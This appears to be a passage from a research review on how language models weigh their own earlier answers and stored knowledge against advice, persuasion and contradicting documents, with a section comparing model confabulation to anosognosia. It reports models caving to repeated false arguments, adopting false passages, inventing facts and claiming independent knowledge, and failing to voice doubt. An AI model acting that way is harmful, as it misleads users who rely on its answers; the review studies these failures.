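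However, naming a model as the author of an answer may have little effect on how it judges that answer. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that 40 model versions rated an answer only 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another model. In a related test, all 34 versions with suitable data corrected every wrong answer, whichever author the prompt named. Those errors were evidently easy to spot, whereas Gemma got only about three-quarters of the latitude questions right. A model's preference for its own answers probably matters most when the right answer is in doubt. Zhuang (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also reports that the bias grows when models perceive that they are in control.

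### Too stubborn and too easily swayed

Gemma held on to answers it could see, but it also gave contrary advice far too much weight. With its first answer hidden, its confidence fell 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes when the adviser disagreed, but changed by only about 1.1 times the prescribed amount when the adviser agreed. With the first answer shown, and after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing it, contrary advice still had twice the effect it should have had.

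The points at which Gemma switched show how extreme this was. Under Bayes' rule, one should switch to a disagreeing adviser's answer only when one's own confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was at least 92% for an adviser that was right 60% of the time, or 96% for one that was right 70% of the time. Advice that is right 50% of the time is worthless on a question with two options, yet Gemma usually followed it when its own confidence was below 77%. Its confidence scores were off by about nine points on average, which is too little to explain these gaps.

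The two errors can occur together because they push in opposite directions. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Gemma's odds should fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, which leaves it 63% sure, so it should keep its answer. The average effects above would give:

- First answer hidden: its confidence falls by 2.58 times the correct 17 points, to about 37%, and it switches.
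- First answer shown: its confidence falls by twice the correct amount, to about 46%, but seeing the answer adds 21 points. It ends up 67% sure and keeps its answer.

In the second case, the two errors nearly cancel out. Someone who looked only at the final answer would find nothing wrong with it.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, or sycophantic. But they note that this doesn't explain why models stick more firmly to an answer they can see, or why they give too much weight only to advice that disagrees with them. GPT-4o showed both errors. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. All these models are now old.

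### Facts that undermine a conclusion

Giving more weight to contrary than to supporting advice is the reverse of confirmation bias, which *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) found in nearly every model it tested. The test uses conclusions that hold until an exception turns up. For example, a model might read that Kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a Kitylu, conclude that Atool glows, and then read that Atool is an exception. The invented words keep the model from relying on prior knowledge. New facts arrive one at a time, and after each one the model says whether the conclusion follows.

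Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases where the model's previous answer was yes, and calculated

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after undermining facts

They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, on two kinds of problem. One kind uses general rules with exceptions, and the other uses properties that pass down a hierarchy of categories. The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type, although one of those 17 gaps was less than one percentage point. The table shows some of the results.

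| Model | Rules with exceptions | Hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.08 | 0.18 |

A model that said yes every time would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every undermining one, giving a gap of 1. GPT-5.1 came close to this on rules with exceptions, where it answered correctly after only 3.5% of the undermining facts. It may have been holding on to its earlier answer, or it may simply be bad at applying exceptions, in which case it would have made the same mistakes without an earlier answer. Hiding the earlier answers from the model, as Kumaran and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

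Some models did not overlook the new fact but still often gave the wrong answer about the conclusion. On the problems with rules, Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models whether each fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly said "weakened" for 95.4% of the undermining facts, but gave the right answer about the conclusion after only 20.3% of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

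The models may have answered "weakened, but still yes" because in ordinary English a fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it. This test uses a stricter rule, under which every such fact overturns the conclusion, so the answer isn't necessarily a failure to act on evidence that the model has understood. The order of the questions also mattered. When the researchers asked about the effect of the fact first, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning recognised 41% of the undermining facts, down from 80%, and its bias gap rose from 0.67 to 0.82. Its recognition of weakening evidence therefore seems to have depended partly on having just reconsidered the conclusion.

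Extended reasoning nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's bias. On rule-based problems where the right answer changed, the model kept its initial answer 48% of the time without reasoning and 3% with it. But reasoning does not reliably remove the bias, since GPT-5-mini also reasons and still had a gap of 0.67. GPT-5-mini often resisted individual facts, but it kept its initial answer throughout in only 2% of the cases where the right answer changed.

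The two studies gave their models different kinds of evidence, which may explain why one found confirmation bias and the other found the reverse. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, an adviser named an alternative answer that the model could adopt. In DERELAB, the model had to work out what the new fact implied, but it could repeat "yes" without doing so.

### A risk estimate carried forward

An earlier answer can also influence a later one without fully determining it. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* measures this influence using intensive-care records. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. With the patient's data unchanged, raising the earlier estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. In a second group of patients, where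 the model predicted who would need drugs to raise their blood pressure, the increase was 24.5 points.

The model therefore carried over about a third of the difference. That is probably too much, because the earlier estimate is unlikely to have added much to the current data. Those data summarised the previous 24 hours, and every assessment took place within 24 hours of admission, so they already covered the period behind any earlier estimate. The model's risk estimates were also barely better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.54).

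When the researchers showed the model its real earlier estimate, its error increased in 46% of cases and decreased in 30%. Average error rose in all eight models they tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Warning Qwen3-8B that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date reduced the estimate's influence by only 1.3 points and slightly increased the average error.

The model did respond to new evidence. Strong signs that a patient was getting worse raised its estimate by 45 points, a larger effect than changing the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%. Equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26 points, so the model would revise a high estimate less readily than a low one.

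This experiment doesn't show that the model favours its *own* estimates. People's judgements shift towards almost any number they have just seen, and the model might have shifted just as far towards a doctor's figure. Attributing the same number to different authors would settle this.

### Giving way under pressure

Other experiments find that models abandon correct answers easily. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), six models answered yes-or-no questions and then read up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. The messages used repetition, logical argument, appeals to credibility or appeals to emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the question again and left that exchange out of the conversation.

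By the fourth message, GPT-4o-mini had switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 28% of the questions, and Llama 3.2 3B on nearly 97%. Most of Llama's changes (82.5%) came after the first message. Qwen 2.5 72B switched on 68% of the questions and the 7B version on 51%, so larger models were not always more resistant. Models switched most often on medical questions.

In a study by Huang and colleagues, asking models to state their confidence made them less resistant to persuasion on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, although it helped Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B in several. The researchers had expected it to increase resistance, as it seems to in people. Telling GPT-4o-mini to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments worked much better, raising its resistance from 60% to 95% on questions chosen because models had previously given way on them. But all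 the arguments in the study were for wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether this instruction would also make the model reject valid corrections.

The six models were small or old, and none was a frontier model. The same is true of most of the seven models in a University of Arizona study that University of Arizona News reported in September 2026. Of these, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements that a user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable by argument, but that ranking means little because it was mainly due to sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

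Some models in the Arizona study alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, a pattern the researchers call "reverberation". A test might therefore show such a model accepting the statement or rejecting it, depending on when the test ended. Four models, including GPT-4o, corrected all their errors when given a second chance.

In similar tests using false claims about films and novels, Claude resisted best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. According to the researcher's account in Stuff (2026), it isn't clear why some models resist better than others.

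### What makes a model hold on or yield

Models tend to keep an earlier answer when they can see it, but social pressure can make them abandon it. In Wu's experiment with chatbot replies, most models usually gave in when a user preferred the other reply, even though they could see their own choice and reasons. Which reply is better is partly a matter of taste, so some of this deference may be reasonable. Kumaran and colleagues' adviser also disagreed with Gemma, but it only reported an answer and its own accuracy, and nobody urged Gemma to change its mind.

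Giving a model a view to defend has a different effect from showing it one of its own answers. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked eight models whether real replies on ChangeMyView would change the original poster's view. The models resisted persuasion less when they played the poster than when they judged as outside observers. When GPT-5.5 played the poster, it accepted replies that had failed to persuade the real person more often than it rejected replies that had succeeded. But the models were role-playing opinions that someone else had written, so this is only weak evidence about how they treat their own answers.

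Models are generally more likely to change their answers when the evidence is stronger. Gemma switched more often as the adviser's stated accuracy rose, whether or not it could see its first answer, and the clinical model's estimates moved further when the changes in a patient's condition were larger. Both models adjusted in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Adding statistics to false arguments had less consistent effects. In Huang and colleagues' study, it made GPT-4o-mini abandon its answer more often on medical questions but made Llama 3.2 3B keep its answer more often in all three subjects.

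Models also yield more when their prior belief is weak. Gemma switched more when it was less confident, and all seven models in the Arizona study were more susceptible to false statements about obscure topics. Some of this is rational under Bayes' rule, because the same evidence should change an uncertain answer more easily than a confident one. A test that compares how often models yield on easy and hard questions therefore can't show a bias unless it also measures their initial confidence.

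## Whether models trust memory over a document that contradicts it

A model's prior can also come from its parametric knowledge, even if the model hasn't stated it in the conversation. In the standard experiment on knowledge conflicts, researchers first ask the model a question without any documents. They then ask it again with a passage that supports a different answer, and record which answer the model gives.

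### From swapped names to convincing passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made their passages by swapping names. In one, the United States declared war in April 1917 on Taiwan instead of Germany, and the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US had fought. The models were versions of T5, which is small and old by today's standards. Depending on the set of questions, a version trained on Google searches went back to its original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about the news did so up to 75% of the time. The study summarises such results as a *memorisation ratio*:

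*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the model gives its original answer, and *p*ₛ is how often it gives the substitute from the passage.

Swapping names in a document produces strange text. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", where the rest of the sentence still describes Washington. The models in that study also kept their memorized answers when given passages like this, but they were very likely to give the false answer when ChatGPT wrote a coherent passage supporting it.

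The models went back to favouring memory when they saw passages on both sides. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it can also be correct under Bayes' rule. If a model is 80% sure of an answer and reads equally strong evidence for and against it, it should still be 80% sure, because the two cancel out.

### When holding on is right

Longpre and colleagues counted "Taiwan" as the right answer because they were testing whether models use the passage. But someone who wants to learn about the First World War needs the model to ignore that passage. The memorisation ratio is the same for both purposes, so a high ratio can mean that a model ignores passages it should follow or that it keeps a correct answer when the passage is false.

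The ratio also leaves out every answer that matches neither source. If a model gives its original answer to 30 questions out of 100, the substitute to 10 and something else to 60, its ratio is 75%, although it gave its original answer only 30% of the time. A low ratio may mean that the document overrode the model's memory or, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, that the model never knew the original answer.

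Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, separate cases where a model should trust its memory from cases where it shouldn't. They paired facts that can't change with false passages, such as one that gives the baseball player Juan Soto's birthplace as Havana instead of Santo Domingo. For facts that changed in 2025, such as which team Soto plays for, they used true passages about the change. The table shows how often six reasoning models gave the answer from the passage.

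| Model | False passage, fact that can't change | True passage, fact that changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 94.0% | 83.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 91.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 76.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 63.7% |

The models that resisted false passages best also tended to accept fewer true updates. Only GPT-OSS-120B accepted true updates more often than false claims, and the difference was small. The two GPT-OSS models differ from the others in the first column mostly because they trust all passages less, so that column alone would overstate how well they judge evidence.

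Wallat and colleagues report that whether a model knew the answer had little effect on how readily it accepted a passage, even though a model that doesn't know where Soto was born has no particular reason to reject Havana. Some of these models lacked many of the answers. Without a passage, Qwen 3 8B answered only 43% of the questions about unchanging facts correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B 57%.

The models could often tell which facts were liable to change, but this didn't help them much. A second model reviewed GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought about unchanging facts and judged that in 79% of them GPT-OSS-120B had considered whether the fact could change, but that it had used this to resolve the conflict in only 3.5%. Telling GPT-OSS-120B to think about whether the answer changes over time raised its accuracy on updated facts from 64% to 75%, but it accepted false claims about unchanging facts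 as often as before.

### False reports of recent events

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,629 questions about news events. About half of the events happened before the models' training data ended, and the rest after. Each question came with a true passage, a false one and one that didn't contain the answer, all written by Gemini 3 Flash in the style of a news report. The researchers also asked each question with no passage.

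The ordinary prompt let models use both the passage and their own knowledge, and told them to give the answer they believed if the two disagreed. A second prompt, "Verify", told them to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, base their answer mainly on it, and abstain if it was unreliable. The table gives the percentage of false passages whose answer the model adopted.

| Model | Earlier events, ordinary | Earlier events, Verify | Later events, ordinary | Later events, Verify |
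|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini adopted more than 91% of the false answers about later events under either prompt. Without a passage, the six models could answer only 1% to 10% of these questions. When the passage was true, GPT-5.1 answered 87% of them correctly. It accepted nearly everything in the passages, true or false, but it had little else to go on because they named no source.

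Earlier events are a better test of whether models hold to what they know. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer to 33% of the questions it had answered correctly unaided and 76% of the others. For o4-mini, the figures were 22% and 54%. Both models therefore adopted false answers less often when they knew the correct ones, but they still sometimes did so, even though their instructions were to give the answer they believed.

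The request to verify made this worse. For example, o4-mini correctly answered under the ordinary prompt that Joe Biden had picked Xavier Becerra as health secretary in December 2020, even though the passage named Julián Castro. Under the Verify prompt, it answered Castro. The instruction to rely mainly on the passage seems to be responsible, rather than the checking. In a separate test on 902 later events, telling o4-mini to prioritise the passage, without asking it to check anything, raised its adoption of false answers from 82% to 97%. With the Verify prompt, the rate was 96%.

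On 552 questions about earlier events, GPT-5.1 answered correctly under the ordinary prompt but adopted the false answer under Verify. A third prompt, which warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first, restored the correct answer on 546 of them. This prompt changed accuracy with true passages by less than one percentage point. A retention rate may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

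For later events, Verify made some models adopt fewer false answers, but they mostly abstained instead of giving the right answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adopting the false answer to 247 questions and abstained on 243 of them. It had less than 2% of the answers in memory, and the prompt told it to abstain when the passage was unreliable, so it could hardly have done better. The bigger problem is that its accuracy with true passages fell by 16 percentage points, while its adoption of false answers fell by 11. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 also lost more right answers than they avoided false ones. Asking these models to check a passage made them less likely to accept passages in general, but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

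### What the task asks for

Much of the disagreement between earlier studies may come from the tasks they used. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) kept the facts the same and changed only the task. Suppose a model has learned that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. It might be given a passage that agrees, a plausible one that credits the gravity of Mars, or an implausible one about a dance party. One task requires the model to answer from memory alone, another to answer from the passage alone, and a third only to copy out a sentence.

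GPT-5.2 was sometimes swayed by a passage when it had to answer from memory, and sometimes resisted the passage when it had to answer from that alone. In the memory task, its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. In the passage task, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. Conflict made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence.

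The questions, each with at least two acceptable answers, came from the same datasets as the plausible passages. A model that switched answers was disobeying the instruction to use its memory, but its new answer may have been as good as the old one. The drop to 33.7% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 was usually wrong about the world.

Sun and colleagues also found that memory can bias a model that grades other models' answers. In one example, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home. The reply matched the reference answer, yes, but also repeated advice from a deliberately absurd passage to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it was only supposed to compare the reply with the reference. In a check of 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less (a kappa of 0.79) than the humans agreed with each other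 (0.90). Some studies of knowledge conflict, including Lai and Huang's, use a model as a grader, so their results may have a similar bias.

### Newer facts that lose to older ones

Models can also hold two conflicting answers in memory. Their training text covers many years, so they may learn the names of both a former head of state and the current one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that ranks the old name higher has also learned the new one. They compared the probabilities that four small models gave the two names in 8,746 cases where one person had succeeded another in a post such as chief executive or head coach.

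A case counted as a conflict if the model preferred the old name when asked who holds the post, but the new name when the question included a suitable date ("As of 2024, who was..."). The new name also had to be reasonably probable with the date, and 4% to 10% of the cases that met this condition were conflicts. In 61% to 81% of the conflicts, putting a date before the original question was enough to make the model prefer the new name. In these cases, the newer fact was present but the model favoured the older one.

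This recovery rate is partly a result of how the researchers selected the cases, since they had already chosen ones in which a date changed the model's preference. It also covers only a small share of outdated answers. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the old name in about 4,700 of the 8,746 cases, but only 596 of those counted as conflicts. In the rest, either the new name was too improbable to count as known or the date didn't change the preference enough. In many of those, the model may well have preferred the old name because it didn't know the new one.

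The study does show that the wording of a prompt matters. Asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact" recovered the new name in only 15% to 42% of conflicts, perhaps because the models couldn't tell what year it was. Shifting the models' activations in the direction associated with adding a date recovered the new name in 29% to 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% for an equally large shift in a random direction. These results are based on probabilities, not written answers. When the models wrote freely, they often didn't name anyone, and no method consistently produced the new name.

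An outdated answer of this kind is not prior-protective in the sense used here, because the model has received no evidence against it. The date specifies the period the question is about, but it is not evidence of who held the post. If adding a date counts as rephrasing, these errors are semantic illusions under Kim and colleagues' definition.

### Whether models mention the conflict

A model can tell the user that its memory and the document disagree, whichever one it follows. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested how often five recent models do this. The tests used two existing sets of conflicts and a new set of passages arguing for wrong answers to exam questions in health, psychology and economics. Every model had answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time without a passage. The models had to write a two-to-four-sentence justification and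 then choose an answer.

Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. The psychology passages misled the models most often, and the models flagged the conflict least often in those passages. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro noted the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification, so a user who saw only the justification could have missed it. Claude Sonnet 5 noted it more often in the justification than in its reasoning.

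Models that mentioned the conflict between the passage and their memory were much more likely to keep the right answer. Detecting the conflict may help a model reject a false passage, but the rejection may also come first, since a model that has rejected a passage can hardly justify its answer without mentioning the disagreement. Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned the conflict but still adopted the false answer.

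Luo and colleagues also put the false documents into realistic requests. In one, a user wants help updating an emergency department's trauma protocol with an article that recommends the wrong procedure for a stab wound to the chest. The article says to drain the space around the lungs instead of the space around the heart. GPT-5.4 tended to complete such tasks but correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Models flagged the conflict about as often in high-stakes requests like the trauma protocol as in low-stakes ones, such as expanding personal study notes.

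The five models flagged nearly all of the documents they had rated least plausible but only about a quarter of those they had rated most plausible. The highest rating meant that a document agreed with established knowledge, so the models had probably accepted some of the unflagged documents as true rather than concealing a contradiction.

Asking a model to compare its memory with the passage may not help either. Lai and Huang tested this on 31 questions about later events that o4-mini had answered correctly without a passage but wrongly under Verify. They told it to state what it knew, assess whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It still adopted the false answer in 27 cases, without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict, and some of its longer replies argued for the false claim. Because o4-mini had already answered all of these questions wrongly under Verify, 27 out of 31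 is not a typical rate.

### Agents that look things up

An agent, a model that uses tools such as web search over many steps, can look for more evidence when its memory and a source disagree. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave agents difficult research questions. The underlying model had answered each one wrongly without tools and kept that answer when asked to check it. Relying on memory is always a mistake on these questions, so they should be a good test for prior-protective behaviour.

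On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, an agent using GPT-5 got 29% right on the 51 questions where GPT-5 had started with a confident wrong belief. It got 28% right on a comparison set, where GPT-5 had almost never had a firm belief. These wrong beliefs therefore seem to have done little harm, though 51 questions is a small sample and the two sets may differ in difficulty. On MoNaCo, whose questions require information from many documents, the same agent scored 30% on the questions GPT-5 had been wrong about and 50% on the comparison set. But GPT-5 had already known the answers to most of that comparison set, which could easily explain the gap.

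The agents were worse at admitting doubt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised conflicts while it worked on BrowseComp with an F1 score of 90%, a measure that counts both missed conflicts and false alarms. It got about 50 of the conflict questions wrong and didn't acknowledge uncertainty in any of those final answers. Across all the agents, when the final answer was wrong, mentions of the right answer were most common in the first tenth of the steps. The agents had often found the right answer early and then failed to use it.

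Agents acknowledged uncertainty much more often when a short addition to the prompt asked them to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, the share of wrong answers in which the GPT-5 agent acknowledged uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the fall in accuracy could be due to chance. They also measured acknowledgement only on wrong answers, so the agent may have started expressing doubt regardless of whether its answer was right.

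## Whether confabulation serves to protect a prior

Models sometimes keep an answer when the evidence is against it, and they sometimes invent facts or reasons. It is tempting to connect the two and say that models invent things as a way of keeping their answers. That claim combines four premises:

1. The model has a prior.
2. It receives evidence against that prior.
3. It produces a false claim or a false reason.
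4. The false claim or reason makes the prior more likely to survive.

A model could invent a reason for keeping its answer and still have kept the answer without it. Most experiments on confabulation and on stubbornness test only some of the premises, and very few test whether an invention has any effect:

| Kind of study | Prior | Contrary evidence | Invention | Effect of the invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
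| Repeating or rephrasing a question | In part | No | Yes | No |
| Removing an image or breaking a tool | No | No | Yes | No |
| Planting a hint | Yes | Weak | In part | No |
| Showing or hiding an earlier answer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contradicting memory with a document | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Editing a stated reason | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |

A model's sticking to an earlier answer and its confabulating can occur separately. Gemma 3 12B kept the latitude answers it could see, although it had given no reasons for them. The model that made up a childhood for itself had no earlier answer to protect.

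### Excuses for a paralysed arm

The idea that confabulation protects beliefs comes largely from neurology. Some people whose left side is paralysed after a stroke in the right hemisphere insist that they can still move it, a condition called anosognosia. *The evolutionary biology of self-deception, laughter, dreaming and depression* (Ramachandran, 1996) reports that such patients often made excuses when they had to use the paralysed arm, such as having arthritis or not feeling like moving it. Bartolomeo (2017) describes these patients as confabulating about their paralysis. All four premises seem to fit: the patient has always believed that the arm works, it fails to move, the patient gives a false reason, and the belief survives.

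Ramachandran proposes that the left hemisphere normally deals with small anomalies by fitting them into the existing story. When an anomaly is too large for that, a mechanism in the right hemisphere, which he calls the "devil's advocate", forces the brain to build a new model from the same data. After some right-hemisphere strokes this no longer happens, so the patient keeps making excuses to fit even large anomalies into the existing story.

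In a podcast interview (You Are Not So Smart, *Transcript*), Ramachandran compares this to a general who is about to attack at dawn. If one scout reports a slightly different count of the enemy at the last minute, the general ignores him. If the scout reports seeing nuclear weapons, the general calls off the attack. Ignoring the first report is partly good reasoning, since one scout who disagrees with all the others is probably wrong. The general also doesn't invent anything, so the comparison is better at explaining why someone might ignore evidence than why they would make up a story about it.

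Other research on the hemispheres suggests that the belief that survives is the invented explanation itself. Marinsek, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, a review whose authors include Gazzaniga, argue that the left hemisphere forms explanations and the right rejects those that don't fit. In one experiment they describe, patients with right-hemisphere damage read two sentences, one of which was misleading on its own, and drew more wrong conclusions when the misleading sentence came first. On this account, a person invents an explanation and then fails to drop it.

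Patients with anosognosia also hold on to beliefs that have nothing to do with their bodies. In *The riddle of anosognosia*, Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013) asked patients to guess a word from increasingly informative clues. Those with anosognosia were overconfident and often kept a wrong guess when a new clue contradicted it. But every patient found the right word after the last clue, which was enough to identify it. This looks like a general difficulty in revising beliefs. If so, the excuses about the arm could result from the belief's survival rather than cause it.

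*Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021) looked more closely at where the revision fails. It studied 26 patients with paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke, 11 of whom had anosognosia. The patients predicted how well they could do everyday two-handed tasks, tried them, rated their attempts and predicted again. Many such patients pay too little attention to their left side. In those with anosognosia, this inattention seemed to affect how much a failed attempt changed their next prediction, but not whether they noticed the failure. Some language models likewise identify a fact as weakening a conclusion and then repeat the conclusion anyway.

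In patients, too, telling a false story and holding a fixed belief can occur separately. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, a 2025 review, reports that clinicians can sometimes redirect patients who confabulate but find it much harder to correct patients with delusions. The review also describes a woman who agreed after repeated confrontation that she was paralysed, because the doctor thought so. When asked very soon afterwards whether she believed it, she said "No", returning to her old belief without needing an excuse.

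The role of the right hemisphere is less certain than the reported rates of anosognosia suggest. The review cites rates of 28% to 85% after right-hemisphere strokes and 0% to 17% after left-hemisphere strokes. But left-hemisphere strokes often damage speech, and *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (2026) cites evidence that researchers have undercounted anosognosia in these patients.

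### When expectations override evidence

In a second account of human confabulation, the brain combines its predictions with what the senses report and weights each by how reliable it seems. If the predictions get too much weight, they override the evidence. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this account to compare psychiatric symptoms with errors in AI systems. One example is Whisper, a speech-recognition system that sometimes transcribes words nobody said, especially when a recording is silent or unclear.

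They caution that human and machine confabulation are alike mainly in behaviour, and that the mechanisms are "fundamentally different". A language model has no memories of events in its life and no conscious self to monitor. The same caution applies to the comparison of a model to an unsupervised left hemisphere, which Smith and colleagues made and de Boer and colleagues repeat.

Even if the predictive account is right about models, it doesn't support the claim that confabulation protects a prior. In Ramachandran's proposal, the false story helps preserve the belief, whereas in the predictive account, the false content results from a prior that already outweighs the evidence. Whisper's errors on silent recordings also occur where evidence is missing, so there is no contrary evidence to protect a prior from.

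### A village in Nebraska

Some of the most direct evidence from language models points the other way. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) examined what models write when a document contradicts their stored knowledge. The test used 200 factual questions, half about subjects with many Wikipedia page views and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer, such as another real director's name when the question asked who directed a film.

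Six models answered under three kinds of prompt, and two of the models did so both with and without extended reasoning. The first prompt included an earlier answer from the same model and then presented the document as a source the user had found. The second told the model to use only the document. The third told it to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In each case, the model wrote out its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then gave its final answer.

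Jeripity Venkata checked how often models that gave the document's false answer claimed to know it independently. A program searched the 2,263 such responses for phrases such as "I know" or "from my training" near the answer, with no mention of the document. It flagged 15.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's responses and 3.6% to 6.2% of the other models'. A manual check suggested that about 40% of the flags were mistaken, which lowers Llama's rate to about 9%, or roughly 33 of its 363 responses.

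In some of these responses, Llama made up facts that supported the document. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, but no such village exists. When another document called something named "Load" a platform game, Llama asserted that there was a video game with that title. These confabulations supported giving up its prior, or at least an answer that its prior didn't favour.

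In the Hague example, though, Llama almost certainly had the Dutch city stored in its weights. Inventing a second The Hague let it accept the document without contradicting what it knew about the first. Similarly, when a document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki. This is close to Ramachandran's idea of fitting an anomaly into an existing story, except that the model changed its answer.

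The study can't show that invented facts support documents more often than priors. Jeripity Venkata looked for them only in responses that followed the document, so an invented fact in favour of the model's own answer would not have counted. All the documents were also false, and a model may have to invent facts to defend a false document when it could cite real ones to defend a correct answer. We should therefore expect inventions on the document's side even if models favour neither side.

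The rates are also weak evidence of how often models invent reasons for changing their minds. When the prompt told models to use only the document, they followed it almost 98% of the time. Those answers must make up roughly two-thirds of the 2,263, and in them the model was obeying an instruction. Finally, nobody tested whether Llama would still have chosen Douglas County without the invented village.

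### The same facts for opposite conclusions

If a model's reasoning defended its answer, the reasoning should change when the answer does. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases in which a model followed a document under one prompt and rejected it under another, then removed phrases such as "the document says" and compared the two pieces of reasoning using embeddings. Their average similarity was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for reasoning about different questions.

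In the Tsutomu Seki case, Claude mentioned that he was an astronomer, helped discover a comet and taught guitar, whether or not it accepted that he was a politician. Much of the reasoning seems to list what the model knows and then add a conclusion, which counts against the idea that models usually build a new case for each answer. But two opposite arguments about the same man would have similar embeddings anyway. GPT-4o's reasoning did change reliably with its answer, though this result comes from only 12 pairs.

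The models' stated confidence better predicted what they did. On obscure questions, models were slightly more confident when they had known the answer beforehand, and they were more likely to follow the document when their confidence was low. A strong prior therefore seems to make a model more likely to keep its answer, but the argument it gives around that answer may play no part.

### One confirmed fact

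Evidence that supports part of an answer might also encourage a model to invent the rest. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) tested this on questions that take several steps. For example, naming the river that runs through the birthplace of a film's director requires knowing the director, the birthplace and the river. Lathkar gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 retrieved passages and zero to three correct intermediate facts. Lathkar argues that one confirmed fact commits the model to filling in the remaining steps from memory, which makes it more confidently wrong.

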